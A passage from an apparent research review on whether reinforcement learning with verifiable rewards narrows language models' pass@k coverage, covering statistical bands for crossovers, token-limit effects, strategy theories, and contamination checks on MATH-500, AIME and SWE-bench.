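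A crossover requires D(k) to be positive at some k and negative at a larger one. Researchers who report uncertainty usually draw a separate error bar at each k. A 95% bar misses the true value 5% of the time, but searching a whole curve for a crossover means relying on many bars. If 128 bars were independent, at least one would miss 99.9% of the time. The bars on a pass@k curve are far from independent, since the estimates at k = 60 and k = 61 reuse the same responses and move almost together. The chance that at least one bar on the curve misses therefore lies between 5% and 99.9%, depending on how strongly the estimates are correlated.

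Yang estimates this correlation from the data with a bootstrap, a method that simulates sampling error by reweighting the observed problems at random. Let ψᵢ(k) be the contribution of problem i, D̂(k) the average over all m problems, and gᵢ a random number drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each round of the bootstrap computes

Z(k) = (1/√m) × Σ gᵢ (ψᵢ(k) − D̂(k))

with the same gᵢ for a problem at every k, which preserves the correlation along the curve. The procedure divides Z(k) by the standard deviation of the contributions at that k and records the largest absolute value anywhere on the curve. After 4,000 rounds, it finds the number c that 95% of these maxima stay below. The band is then D̂(k) plus or minus c standard errors, and it contains the whole true curve about 95% of the time.

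In the main test, the multiplier c was about 2.55, compared with 1.96 for a single error bar and about 3.5 for a Bonferroni correction for 128 separate tests, which ignores the correlation. The band supports a crossover if it is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k. It also gives a range for the first k at which the trained model falls behind.

### Retesting the published crossovers

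Yang first tested nine public RLVR-trained models at token limits of about 3,000 to 16,000, close to those in the original studies. Four of the nine were SimpleRL-Zoo models that Yue and colleagues had used as evidence for sharpening. Half of the 1,000 test problems came from MATH-500, and half came from the training set of DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning on competition mathematics.

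All four of those models fell behind their base models in the raw estimates, at values of k between 25 and 74. Only the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model met the criterion for a crossover. Its band was below zero from k = 114 onwards, but by less than 0.1 points. Testing four models gives four chances of a false positive, so Holm's correction requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/4, or 0.0125. The smallest, the Qwen model's, was 0.017, which means none of the nine models showed a crossover that survived the correction.

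This result weakens the evidence from individual curves but doesn't refute Yue and colleagues. The three larger Qwen models scored an estimated 1.7 to 2.5 points below their base models at k = 128, as sharpening predicts, but these estimates aren't independent because they come from the same set of problems. Yang also used different problems from Yue and colleagues and tested these models only up to k = 128, whereas Yue and colleagues went up to 1,024 on AIME.

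Two of the other models, both trained from Qwen2.5-1.5B, stayed ahead of their base model at every k, by 29 and 38 points at k = 128. The base model failed to finish 78% of its responses within 8,000 tokens, so much of the lead may come from the trained models learning to end their responses. These results are therefore not clear evidence of new ability.

### How the token limit changes the verdict

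Starting models often write longer, less focused responses than their trained versions, so a low token limit cuts off more of their responses. Yang measured this effect by testing DeepScaleR and its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on the same 1,000 problems at three token limits.

| Token limit | Responses cut off: starting model | Responses cut off: DeepScaleR | D(1), in points | D at the largest k, in points | Verdict |
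|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 | +0.5 (k = 64) | No crossing |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (k = 256) | Visible crossing, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (k = 64) | Supported crossing |

A researcher could therefore have reported either that DeepScaleR falls behind the starting model or that it never does, depending on the token limit. The limit also changes how much training appears to help when each model gets one sample per problem. About 60% of DeepScaleR's lead at 8,000 tokens disappeared at 32,000, so most of that lead came from the starting model reaching the lower limit. The evidence for the crossing at 32,000 is weaker than the table suggests, because neither half of the problem set was large enough to establish it alone.

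A tight token limit can also hurt the trained model more than its starting model. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, DeepScaleR and ProRL (Nvidia's 1.5-billion-parameter model from its prolonged-training project) beat their starting model with one sample at 8,000 tokens, and neither had a supported crossing. At 2,000 tokens, the limit cut off 50% of the starting model's programs and 61% to 82% of the trained models', and both trained models scored significantly lower than the starting model at every k up to 64. Distilled models are especially vulnerable because they reason at length. *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands* (2025) reports that setting the maximum length too low sharply reduced the pass@k of models distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

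Raising the limit does not always solve the problem. Yang gave Qwen2.5-1.5B 32,000 tokens instead of 8,000, and it still failed to finish 76.9% of its responses, with pass@1 unchanged at 4.3%. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, where most responses that exceeded 32,000 tokens also exceeded 64,000. Such responses go unfinished because of the model's behaviour rather than the limit, though a different prompt or stopping rule might still recover some ability.

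### New problems at 32,000 tokens

For a cleaner test, Yang assembled 1,060 competition problems from OlympiadBench, AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and an English version of China's university entrance examination, and removed any that appeared in DeepScaleR's training set or elsewhere in the study. He fixed the analysis plan before sampling, set the limit at 32,768 tokens and drew 128 responses per problem from each model. The test included DeepScaleR, ProRL and two 7-billion-parameter models, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B.

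| Trained model | Responses cut off: starting model | Responses cut off: trained model | D(1), in points | D(128), in points | Range for the first k at which it falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 7.8% | 0.7% | +7.6 | −2.0 | 11 to 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | 7.8% | 0.03% | +11.4 | −2.1 | 12 to 63 |
| AceReason-7B | 2.8% | 0.2% | +5.3 | +0.8 | No supported loss |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2.8% | 7.6% | +3.7 | −0.1 | No supported loss |

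Both crossovers in the smaller models remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The remaining truncation can't explain them, because it mostly affected the starting model, which overtook its trained versions anyway. Yang checked this for DeepScaleR by assuming that some share of the starting model's failed, truncated responses would have been correct with a higher token limit. The crossover remained supported for any share up to 83%. Counting more of these responses as correct increases DeepScaleR's later deficit but shrinks its early lead, so the crossover loses support only when that lead becomes too small to establish.

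The results for the 7-billion-parameter models are weaker evidence that no crossover exists. AceReason was clearly ahead up to k = 33, but its lead had shrunk to 0.8 points by k = 128 and might disappear with more samples. The two pairs also differ in training data and methods as well as model size.

All four comparisons also began from models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, not from true base models.

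### More problems or more samples

Failing to find a crossover is weak evidence that none exists if the test was too small. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. Yang estimated it by simulating new data from statistical models fitted to the results. For ProRL at 16,000 tokens, where the estimated loss was 0.9 points at k = 256, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem had a 21% chance of detecting any loss.

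The variance of the estimated difference shows how to spend a fixed sampling budget:

variance of D̂(k) = (1/m) × (variation between problems + sampling noise within problems)

Drawing more samples per problem reduces only the second term in the brackets, while adding problems reduces the effect of both. For detecting DeepScaleR's small loss at 16,000 tokens with about a million responses in total from the two models, 4,000 problems with 128 samples each would give a power of 0.88 at the 1% significance level. With 1,000 problems and 512 samples each, the power would be 0.49.

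Each problem still needs at least as many samples as the largest k being compared. In the raw estimates, ProRL at 16,000 tokens fell behind the base model only at k = 56 and above. With 64 samples per problem, even 32,000 problems would give a 9% chance of detecting this loss at the 5% significance level, because the measured curve would end at k = 64, soon after the loss began. With 256 samples per problem, 8,000 problems would raise that chance to 98%.

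AIME's small size is a serious limitation. One year's papers contain 30 problems, so a loss of two percentage points is less than one problem. Taking thousands of samples measures performance on those 30 problems more precisely, but it can't establish a loss of that size for competition problems in general.

### Problems that lock onto a wrong answer

Averages also hide large differences between problems. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, it solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Yang split the trained model's responses to each problem into two halves. The halves had 53 and 52 correct responses out of 64 on the first problem and none on the second, so sampling noise can't explain the difference.

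This contradicts a simple picture of sharpening in which a problem's success rate before training, p, determines its success rate afterwards, q. A common form of that picture is

log(q / (1 − q)) = β × log(p / (1 − p)) + γ

When β is above 1, training raises the success rate on problems that start above some break-even rate and lowers it on harder ones. Yang fitted a single curve to ProRL's results and got a β of 1.81, which would mean that training lowers a 1% success rate to about 0.3%. A statistical model that lets equally hard problems respond differently to training fitted far better, with a β of 0.84. It predicts that problems starting at 1% rise to about 7% on average. Training therefore seems to raise the success rate on most hard problems but greatly lower it on a few.

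This spread is enough to lower pass@k. Suppose that two problems each have a success rate of 1%, and training raises one to 2% and lowers the other to zero. Average accuracy with one sample is still 1%, but average pass@256 falls from 92% to 50%, because the second problem can no longer be solved at any k.

DeepScaleR and ProRL each lost 33 of the 1,060 new problems (3.1%), which the starting model solved at least once and the trained model never did. They gained only 12 and 11, respectively. Yang reports that removing the lost problems eliminates both crossovers, but this is guaranteed at k = 128, where D(k) is the number gained minus the number lost, divided by the number of problems. The trained models' responses are better evidence of why they lost these problems. On DeepScaleR's 33 lost problems, 99.1% of its 4,224 responses ended normally with a boxed answer, and a more lenient checker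 found no correct answers that the original had missed. The most common wrong answer typically accounted for 51% of the responses to a problem, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the model still solved.

One of these problems is to find the volume left in a unit cube after removing all points within a certain distance of any corner. The eight removed pieces overlap slightly, so the correct answer is 179/250, but ignoring the overlaps gives 89/125. The starting model found the correct answer once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR gave the incorrect answer, 89/125, in 125 of its 128 attempts. In one response it identified a point that belonged to two of the pieces, but then rejected that finding and returned to the wrong answer.

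Some of the apparent losses must still be due to chance, because 128 attempts can miss a rare correct answer even if training changed nothing. To check this, Yang took the 22 problems that ProRL had lost in the earlier test at 16,000 tokens and sampled another 4,096 responses to each. Thirteen of them still had no correct answer among the new responses or the original 256, so most of these losses were real for any practical number of attempts.

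On nine of the lost problems, Yang gave ProRL the beginning of a correct solution written by its starting model and let it continue. None of the continuations succeeded with up to 128 tokens of the solution, 2.3% succeeded with 2,048, and 17.2% succeeded with 4,096, which was most of a typical solution. Most of those successes came from a single problem. In other experiments, two opening tokens were enough to make a base model much more accurate. The difference suggests that training had changed ProRL's decisions throughout the solution.

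### Controlled runs to 4,096 samples

Yang also trained his own models from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a true base model. Four runs used GRPO for 100 updates with 4, 8 or 16 responses per problem, and one of the four had a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model. A fifth run used SFT on 1,405 problems with reference solutions. He tested all of them on 3,000 new problems with 256 samples each, then drew 4,096 fresh samples on the 700 hardest.

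| Training | First k behind the base model | D(4,096), in points | 95% band at k = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, 4 responses | 214 | −0.33 | −0.97 to +0.30 |
| GRPO, 8 responses | 178 | −0.57 | −1.22 to +0.09 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 234 | −0.53 | −1.21 to +0.14 |
| GRPO, 4 responses, weaker penalty | 216 | −0.47 | −1.10 to +0.17 |
| SFT | Never | +0.80 | +0.23 to +1.37 |

The GRPO models fell behind near k = 200 and stayed behind in the raw estimates, but by only 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. The band supports a crossover only for the run with eight responses, and at k = 4,096 every GRPO band includes zero. The evidence that SFT stayed ahead is stronger because its band is above zero at every k.

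With one sample the order reversed, and GRPO with eight responses gained 23 points over the base model while SFT gained 12. GRPO had narrowed the range of answers much more than SFT had. In a separate test on 1,000 problems with 256 samples each, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, the SFT model 8.6, and the GRPO models about four. But SFT also got information from the reference solutions that GRPO didn't, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm. The GRPO runs were also 17 to 30 times shorter than the training of DeepScaleR or ProRL.

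These runs also tested forecasts for large k. Statistical models fitted to the first 256 samples located the GRPO crossings fairly well, at k = 196 to 321. At k = 4,096, they wrongly predicted that the SFT model would be behind and that one of the GRPO models would be ahead.

### Why training loses some problems

In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Todd Zhou develops the explanation, also suggested by Kim and colleagues' results, that updates from other problems eliminate a rare correct solution before GRPO can reinforce it. In Zhou's simplified version, the model learns to reliably solve problems whose base success rate is above a threshold and loses the ability to solve the rest.

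To test the idea, Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B with an added rule. If the base model failed a training problem in all eight attempts, the update for that problem only kept the model close to the base model. On the Omni-MATH test problems, pass@256 averaged 73.0% over three runs with the rule and 68.3% with ordinary GRPO, compared with 69.1% for the base model. The rule's advantage over ordinary GRPO is well outside the variation between runs. The drop from the base model to ordinary GRPO is not, since a 95% interval based on the three GRPO runs extends from about 66.7% to 69.9% and includes the base model's score. It is also unclear how much independent evidence the base and GRPO results add, because Zhou describes new runs of 1,000 steps, yet the averages at k = 1 and k = 256 equal, to one decimal place, those that Yue and colleagues reported after 150 steps.

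Zhou finds the damage in problems that the base model solves less than 10% of the time but can usually solve with many samples. In a separate set of 3,000 problems, GRPO lost an average of 654 such problems, and the added rule reduced this to 91. But the paper's appendix gives a total of only 201 lost problems across all difficulty levels. If both counts refer to the same set, at least one is wrong, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

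Yang's results fit the general idea better than the threshold. Two problems with the same base success rate shouldn't end up on opposite sides of the threshold, and the AIME problem that fell to zero had started at 11%, so a group of eight responses would include a correct one 60% of the time. Increasing the group size from 4 to 16 in the controlled runs also made little difference. More importantly, models in those runs stopped solving some problems that were not in the training set, so a full explanation has to cover how training on some problems hurts performance on others.

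Yinuo Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, offers one based on solution strategies that many problems share. Suppose that a model chooses strategy j with probability wⱼ, and that strategy j solves problem x with probability qₓⱼ. The success rate on the problem is then

pₓ = Σ wⱼ qₓⱼ

Training multiplies each strategy's probability wⱼ by e^(τfⱼ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here fⱼ is the strategy's average success over all problems, and τ measures the amount of training. This shifts probability toward strategies that work on many problems.

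For example, suppose strategy A solves 70% of problems, strategy B solves a different 20%, and neither solves the remaining 10%. The base model uses A 60% of the time and B 40%. After training, it uses A 95% of the time and B 5%.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| Pass@10 | 89.9% | 78.0% |

The problems that need strategy B have become harder for the model after training, although nothing about them suggests that it lacked the ability to solve them. This also explains how two problems with equal base success rates can have different rates after training, since one may depend on a strategy that training favours and the other on a strategy that it suppresses.

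Liu proves that if each strategy is the only way to solve some problems, any gain in pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one problem. A crossover also requires that only strategies with below-average success can solve the hardest problems. If a more successful strategy can also solve them, the base model need not overtake the trained one. The theory is therefore consistent with both the crossovers in the 1.5-billion-parameter models and their absence in the larger ones, but no one has measured whether its conditions hold in either case.

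Liu concludes more broadly that reinforcement learning can't widen the range of problems a model solves. This depends on the assumption that a model has a fixed set of strategies, each with a fixed success rate, so training can't create a new strategy or improve the execution of an old one. Liu trained no models and checked the theory against Zhou's published curve, where the only evidence of a crossover is the 0.8-point difference at k = 256.

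Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) combine a similar theory with experiments in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and compared the base and trained models using up to 1,024 samples per problem and a limit of 32,768 tokens. On mathematics, pass@1 usually rose while pass@1,024 fell. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and pass@1,024 from 34.0% to 51.0%. Adding 5,000 coding problems to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1,024 on CodeContests. According to their theory, coverage grows when training favours a rare strategy that the test problems need, and shrinks when training suppresses one.

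They also looked for the strategies in the responses, using a language model to group each model's 16 responses to each of 240 questions by main approach. The average number of approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training, as the theory predicts. But 12.7% of the trained model's responses used an approach absent from the base model's 16 responses to the same question. Some of these approaches may be new, and others may be ones that the base model uses less than once in 16 attempts.

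### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

To isolate the effect of training, researchers need to compare the trained model with the exact model from which training began, using the same problems, verifier, temperature and top-p for both. They also need to score truncated responses by the same rule. In *GlyphBench* (2026), a response that hits the token limit can still count as correct if the grader finds an answer in it, while in Yang's tests it counts as wrong unless it has reached a boxed answer. The limit should be high enough that it rarely cuts off either model, and researchers should report how often it does. Since the best prompt can differ between the two models, researchers should try several on both.

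Both models also need the same number of samples per problem. The comparison requires repeated training runs as well. Yang's band covers the choice of problems and the randomness of the responses, but only for one trained model. Another run of the same training could produce a different curve.

Two models can use different amounts of computation to generate the same number of samples. On a set of reasoning puzzles in *GlyphBench*, reinforcement learning reduced the average response from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, so 64 responses from the trained model used about as many tokens as 41 from the base model. Using the same number of samples is the natural choice for testing which problems a model can ever solve, but a developer choosing a model for practical use would do better to compare them using the same total computation.

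## Memorised problems and how to check for them

A model that saw a test problem and its solution during training may produce the right answer from memory. Estimates at large k are especially vulnerable to this. If a model recalls a published solution in only 1% of its samples, this adds one percentage point to its pass@1 on that problem but gives it a pass@256 of 92%. Checks of the reasoning, such as CoT-Pass@K, don't help, because a recalled textbook solution is valid at every step.

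Reinforcement learning can also seem to teach a model to solve a problem when it only makes the model recall a memorised solution more often. If training raises the share of samples that contain the memorised solution from 1% to 80%, pass@1 improves as much as if the model had learned to solve the problem. Pass@256 hardly changes, because the base model could already recall the solution at least once in 256 samples. Supporters of the sharpening view predict this same pattern, so a contaminated test set can favour their view regardless of what training does on unfamiliar problems.

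### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also appear in a test problem. Few developers publish their training data, although the Allen Institute publishes Olmo's. The search misses paraphrases, translations and versions in different notation. It can also raise false alarms. Many AIME problems end by stating that m and n are relatively prime positive integers and asking for m + n, so a search for runs of eight words would match pages about different problems. Even a true match doesn't show that the model has memorised the problem, or that the data included its answer.

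### Completing a truncated problem

Researchers without access to the data can instead test whether the model has memorised the problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave models the first part of each problem and measured how often a model reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the correct answer to the full problem. The table gives the results for prompts containing the first 60% of each problem, with greedy decoding and no chat template.

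| Test set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: exact completion | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama-3.1-8B: exact completion | Llama-3.1-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 43.4% | 0% | 1.2% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 2.9% | 0% | 1.1% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.0% |

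Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, before LiveMathBench and AIME 2025, so those two sets can be compared with the older MATH-500. Qwen2.5 exactly completed the text of more than half of the problems in MATH-500 but none in either newer set, which is strong evidence that its training data included much of MATH-500.

A model that reproduces a question may not remember the answer, because it might complete the question and then solve it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 72.2% of the full MATH-500 problems. If it had solved the same share of the questions it completed exactly, and no others, it would have answered about 39% of the truncated problems correctly. It actually answered 53.6% correctly. The excess may come from remembered answers, but the remembered questions could also be easier than average, and some inexact completions may have kept the original meaning.

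The same experiments cast doubt on AIME 2024 as a test of this model. With 16 samples per problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 18.3% on the full problems and 14.2% when given only the first 40% of each one. On AIME 2025, the same truncation reduced its score from 6.9% to zero. Most of its AIME 2024 score therefore probably depended on recalling at least the questions.

Minerva is a useful exception, since Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed only one of its 272 problems in Wu and colleagues' test. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model led its RLVR-trained version by about nine points on Minerva. Recall is a less likely explanation for that crossover than for those on AIME 2024 or MATH-500, although Wu and colleagues didn't test the larger model.

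The test can produce false alarms when little of the problem is missing. Given the first 80% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly completed five of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which it could hardly have memorised. *How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) examines this effect at a 60% cut, where the test flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of the MATH-500 problems with eight or fewer words missing, but on only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing. Longer passages are harder to remember as well as harder to guess, so the difference isn't all due to false alarms. On 60 problems from AIME 2025 and 2026, a looser measure of similarity flagged four for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, while exact matching flagged none.

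The test can also miss problems that a model has memorised. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B-Base, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, completed 32.0% of them exactly, while the tuned Qwen3-8B completed only 5.8%. Tuning probably taught the model to respond to the text instead of continuing it, without erasing the memory. So a low completion rate for a tuned model is weak evidence that its base model hadn't seen the problems.

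### Problems published after the training cutoff

A model can't have memorised a problem that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. Dates are easy to check, but it is safer to compare the problem's date with the model's release date than with its stated cutoff, because developers may add newer text during mid-training. A new contest may also reuse old ideas. *How Much Is Left Matters* notes that MathArena, which runs models on recent competitions, found that similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest.

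A model can score lower on new problems because they are harder or because it can't recall their solutions. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) compares one model's scores on problems from before and after its July 2024 cutoff. The model solved 58.5% of AIME problems from 1983 to 2024 but 36.7% of those from 2025. The paper attributes the drop to difficulty, because the model finished its reasoning on 62.0% of the older problems and 36.7% of the new ones, and every finished answer on the new ones was correct. But a model that half-remembers a solution may also finish more often, so these results don't separate the two explanations. The unfinished responses are stronger evidence of recall, because the model still gave the correct answer in 6.6% of them on the older problems and in none on the new ones.

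The AIME 2026 problems date from February 2026, so older models are less likely to have memorised them. *Seirênes* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these problems from 5.3% to 17.8%. The model was over a year old when the contest took place, so recall of the problems can't plausibly explain the gain, though better formatting could. The completion tests on AIME 2026 in *How Much Is Left Matters* also used tuned models, so neither study shows what a 2026 base model has memorised. A base model trained after February 2026 may have been trained on these problems, so an evaluator would need problems from a later contest to test it.

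### Altered and newly written problems

Changing the numbers in a known problem makes a recalled answer wrong. One MATH-500 problem is to count the integers n greater than 1 for which 2^24 is a perfect nth power. The answer is 7, because 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Qwen2.5-7B wrote out the rest of this question from the first few words alone, then solved it. Changing 2^24 to 2^36 makes the answer 8, so a model that still answers 7 has probably recalled the original. A model that has memorised the method would still pass, and it is debatable whether that should count against it, since students also learn methods from worked solutions. The new numbers can also make a problem easier or harder, so a small drop in score isn't proof of recall.

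Newly written problems avoid more of these difficulties. Wu and colleagues built RandomCalculation, a set of arithmetic expressions generated by a program, to test whether reinforcement learning helps when a model cannot recall the answer. Each expression has 1 to 20 operations on integers from 0 to 100 and on fractions, squares and cubes built from them. There are so many possible expressions that a model is very unlikely to have seen a long one.

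The answers often have many decimal places, so a reward for exact answers alone would almost never be paid. The researchers instead gave partial credit. For a response a and a correct answer b, the reward was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + ε), 1)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems with five or ten operations and tested it on 300 others. Under correct rewards, performance rose steadily and passed the average of the best reward in 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded as the number of operations increased, and inverted rewards made performance collapse.

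The experiment shows that Qwen can learn from correct rewards without recalling test answers. It is weaker evidence that training went beyond the base model's latent capability, because most crossovers appear at far more than 16 attempts. Long arithmetic also differs from competition mathematics in ways other than novelty. For instance, it mainly tests exact calculation, while MATH-500 problems also require choosing a method.

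Newly written questions can still be about material a model saw in training. In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) had software engineers write 284 tasks about 18 public code repositories. They compared the models' submissions with the reference solutions on the test-writing and refactoring tasks and found no clear evidence of leaked solutions. The models may still have known the repositories well from training.

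### Why random rewards raised Qwen's scores

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave the most striking sign that something was wrong with the standard comparisons. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO but assigned the rewards at random. The model's MATH-500 score still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for rewards based on the correct answers. Random rewards carry no information about the correct answers, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. The same training often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

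Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one update can change a token's probability, usually to 20% in either direction. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 50% reaches the upper limit at 60%, but one with a probability of 85% would reach it only at an impossible 102%, so the upper limit never restrains it. Under random rewards, upward and downward changes should roughly cancel, but according to this account the uneven limit leaves a net push towards whatever the model already tends to do.

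The two groups disagree about which habit this push strengthens. Shao and colleagues think it is "code reasoning", in which the model writes a program as part of its solution without running it. The share of responses that did this rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. Wu and colleagues think it is recalling memorised answers, which already have a high probability on MATH-500. Their account also predicts the weak effect of random rewards on RandomCalculation, where the model has no answers to recall.

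Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject the clipping explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens, and removing it often improved the results. They also argue that contamination can't be the cause, because random rewards raised the MATH-500 score of a distilled Llama model from 65.6% to 76.6% before training became unstable. But they acknowledge that this model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so the result doesn't rule out recall.

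The researchers' own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to strong models. Suppose that n of the G responses to a problem are correct. Correct rewards would give those responses a total advantage of n(G − n)/G over the group average, while random rewards give them zero on average. The expected loss is small when nearly all responses are correct, but it is equally small when nearly all are wrong, so the formula alone doesn't explain why only strong models benefit. The researchers add that strong models have fewer wrong responses that could be rewarded by mistake. This explains why random rewards might do little harm, but it doesn't explain the 21-point gain.

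Formatting could account for much of the gain credited to reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues found that, without any further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that adding a single worked example to the prompt raised the same model's score from 51.0% to 75.4%. It also reports that about 20% of the model's MATH-500 responses ended in repetition, which can prevent it from giving a final answer. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that several papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported starting scores that were too low, and that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training.

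The formatting and recall explanations can both be true. The 72.2% score without a template probably includes recalled answers, since the model correctly answered 41.2% of the problems when given only the first 40% of each. Random rewards may have taught it a format in which it could use both its memory and its mathematical skill.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. On MATH-500, training with incorrect rewards made the correct answers less surprising to Qwen2.5-Math-7B but made the full text of the problems and answers more surprising. Neither Llama nor OLMo showed this split. The researchers traced the change to a few layers in the middle of the network and could raise or lower performance on contaminated problems by adjusting neurons there. However, they treated every problem that went from wrong to right during training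 as leaked, so their "memorised" group could include some problems that the model solved only because its format improved. They also treated Minerva as contaminated because its scores changed a great deal, although Wu and colleagues' completion test found almost no recall on it.

Recall can't explain every gain from random rewards. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports gains on newly generated arithmetic word problems. In one experiment, the researchers took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from just after the start of mid-training. They trained both on identical responses with identical random rewards, 16 times each. When the mid-training version had written the responses, it gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier version gained 2.9.

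The content of the prompt mattered too. When the researchers replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, the best run of a later OLMo checkpoint improved its score from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The prompts contained no problem whose answer the model could recall, so it must have been drawing on general habits for doing mathematics.

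These results conflict with the RandomCalculation results less than they seem to. The large gains came from the best of many runs, and the average gain was much smaller, so a study with only a few runs could easily find no reliable improvement. Picking the best run also requires an answer key, even though the training didn't use one.

The effect isn't confined to Qwen or to mathematics either. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, which suggests that the fit between a model and a task matters. Under all of these explanations, a large gain by Qwen on MATH-500 is weak evidence that a training method teaches mathematics, unless the gain also appears on new problems and exceeds the gain from random rewards and better prompts. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in verifiers, cites a similar case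 in which Qwen2.5-7B rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 when the rewards on 40% of the training questions were reversed. Its score with correct rewards was four points higher.

### Recall on SWE-bench

SWE-bench is even more exposed, because its issues and their fixes come from popular public projects. In 2025, Liang and colleagues tested for recall by giving models the text of an issue, without the code, and asking which file needed editing. *Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) reports that the models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench and up to 53% on outside tasks. Models can therefore work out the file up to 53% of the time from the issue and general knowledge of how programmers organise code, so only the excess suggests recall of SWE-bench or its projects.

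OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified because of faulty tests as well as contamination. According to Song's summary, OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had failed and found that faulty tests caused 59.4% of the failures. Some tests required a particular implementation, and others checked behaviour that the issue didn't mention. Such tests lower the scores of models that write a correct but different fix. They also increase the advantage a model gets from memorisation, because a model that has memorised the original fix can meet a requirement it couldn't have inferred from the issue.

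Song also tested for recall by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the same task in five separate sessions, assuming that memory produces the same fix each time and reasoning produces different ones. On two of nine tasks, the model, without seeing the code, wrote the same fix in all five sessions, and that fix was close or identical to the official one. The model wrote varied fixes for another task that researchers had suspected of contamination. Nine tasks are too few to estimate the rate of recall for the whole test set, and a bug with one obvious short fix would also produce identical answers.

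*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) covered SWE-bench Verified more widely. Experts split each issue into small pieces and revealed them to the model one at a time, without the code or tests. After each step, they checked whether the model had produced task details it hadn't yet been shown. Every model tested gave clear evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual fix or its tests on more than 18%.

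The 18% figure is the stronger evidence, because a model is less likely to guess the lines of a fix than the name of a file. The experiment covered only SWE-bench Verified, so it doesn't show how often the experts would have found apparent recall on tasks the model couldn't have seen.

A second experiment in the same paper has such a control. The researchers reworded the issues, reordered the code, rewrote parts of it without changing what it did, and renamed files and functions. For example, Django's QuerySet might become LedgerSuite. Scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points, and renaming caused the largest drop of any single change. The same changes didn't lower scores on tasks created after the models' release, although the models needed more steps, so the changes hadn't simply made every task harder. But the newer tasks also come from a wider range of projects,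 so the drop on SWE-bench Verified may partly reflect the loss of an advantage that a human expert would also have, general familiarity with famous code.

*BenchChecker* (Wu, He et al., 2026) estimates exposure instead of recall. It first tests whether a project was in the model's training data by giving the model the beginnings of distinctive, repeated snippets of the project's code and counting how often it continues them exactly. If a model that had never seen the project would succeed 10% of the time, six or more successes in 20 independent attempts would happen only about 1% of the time. The method then checks whether the official fix was still in the project's code at the training cutoff. If both are true, the fix was probably in the training data.

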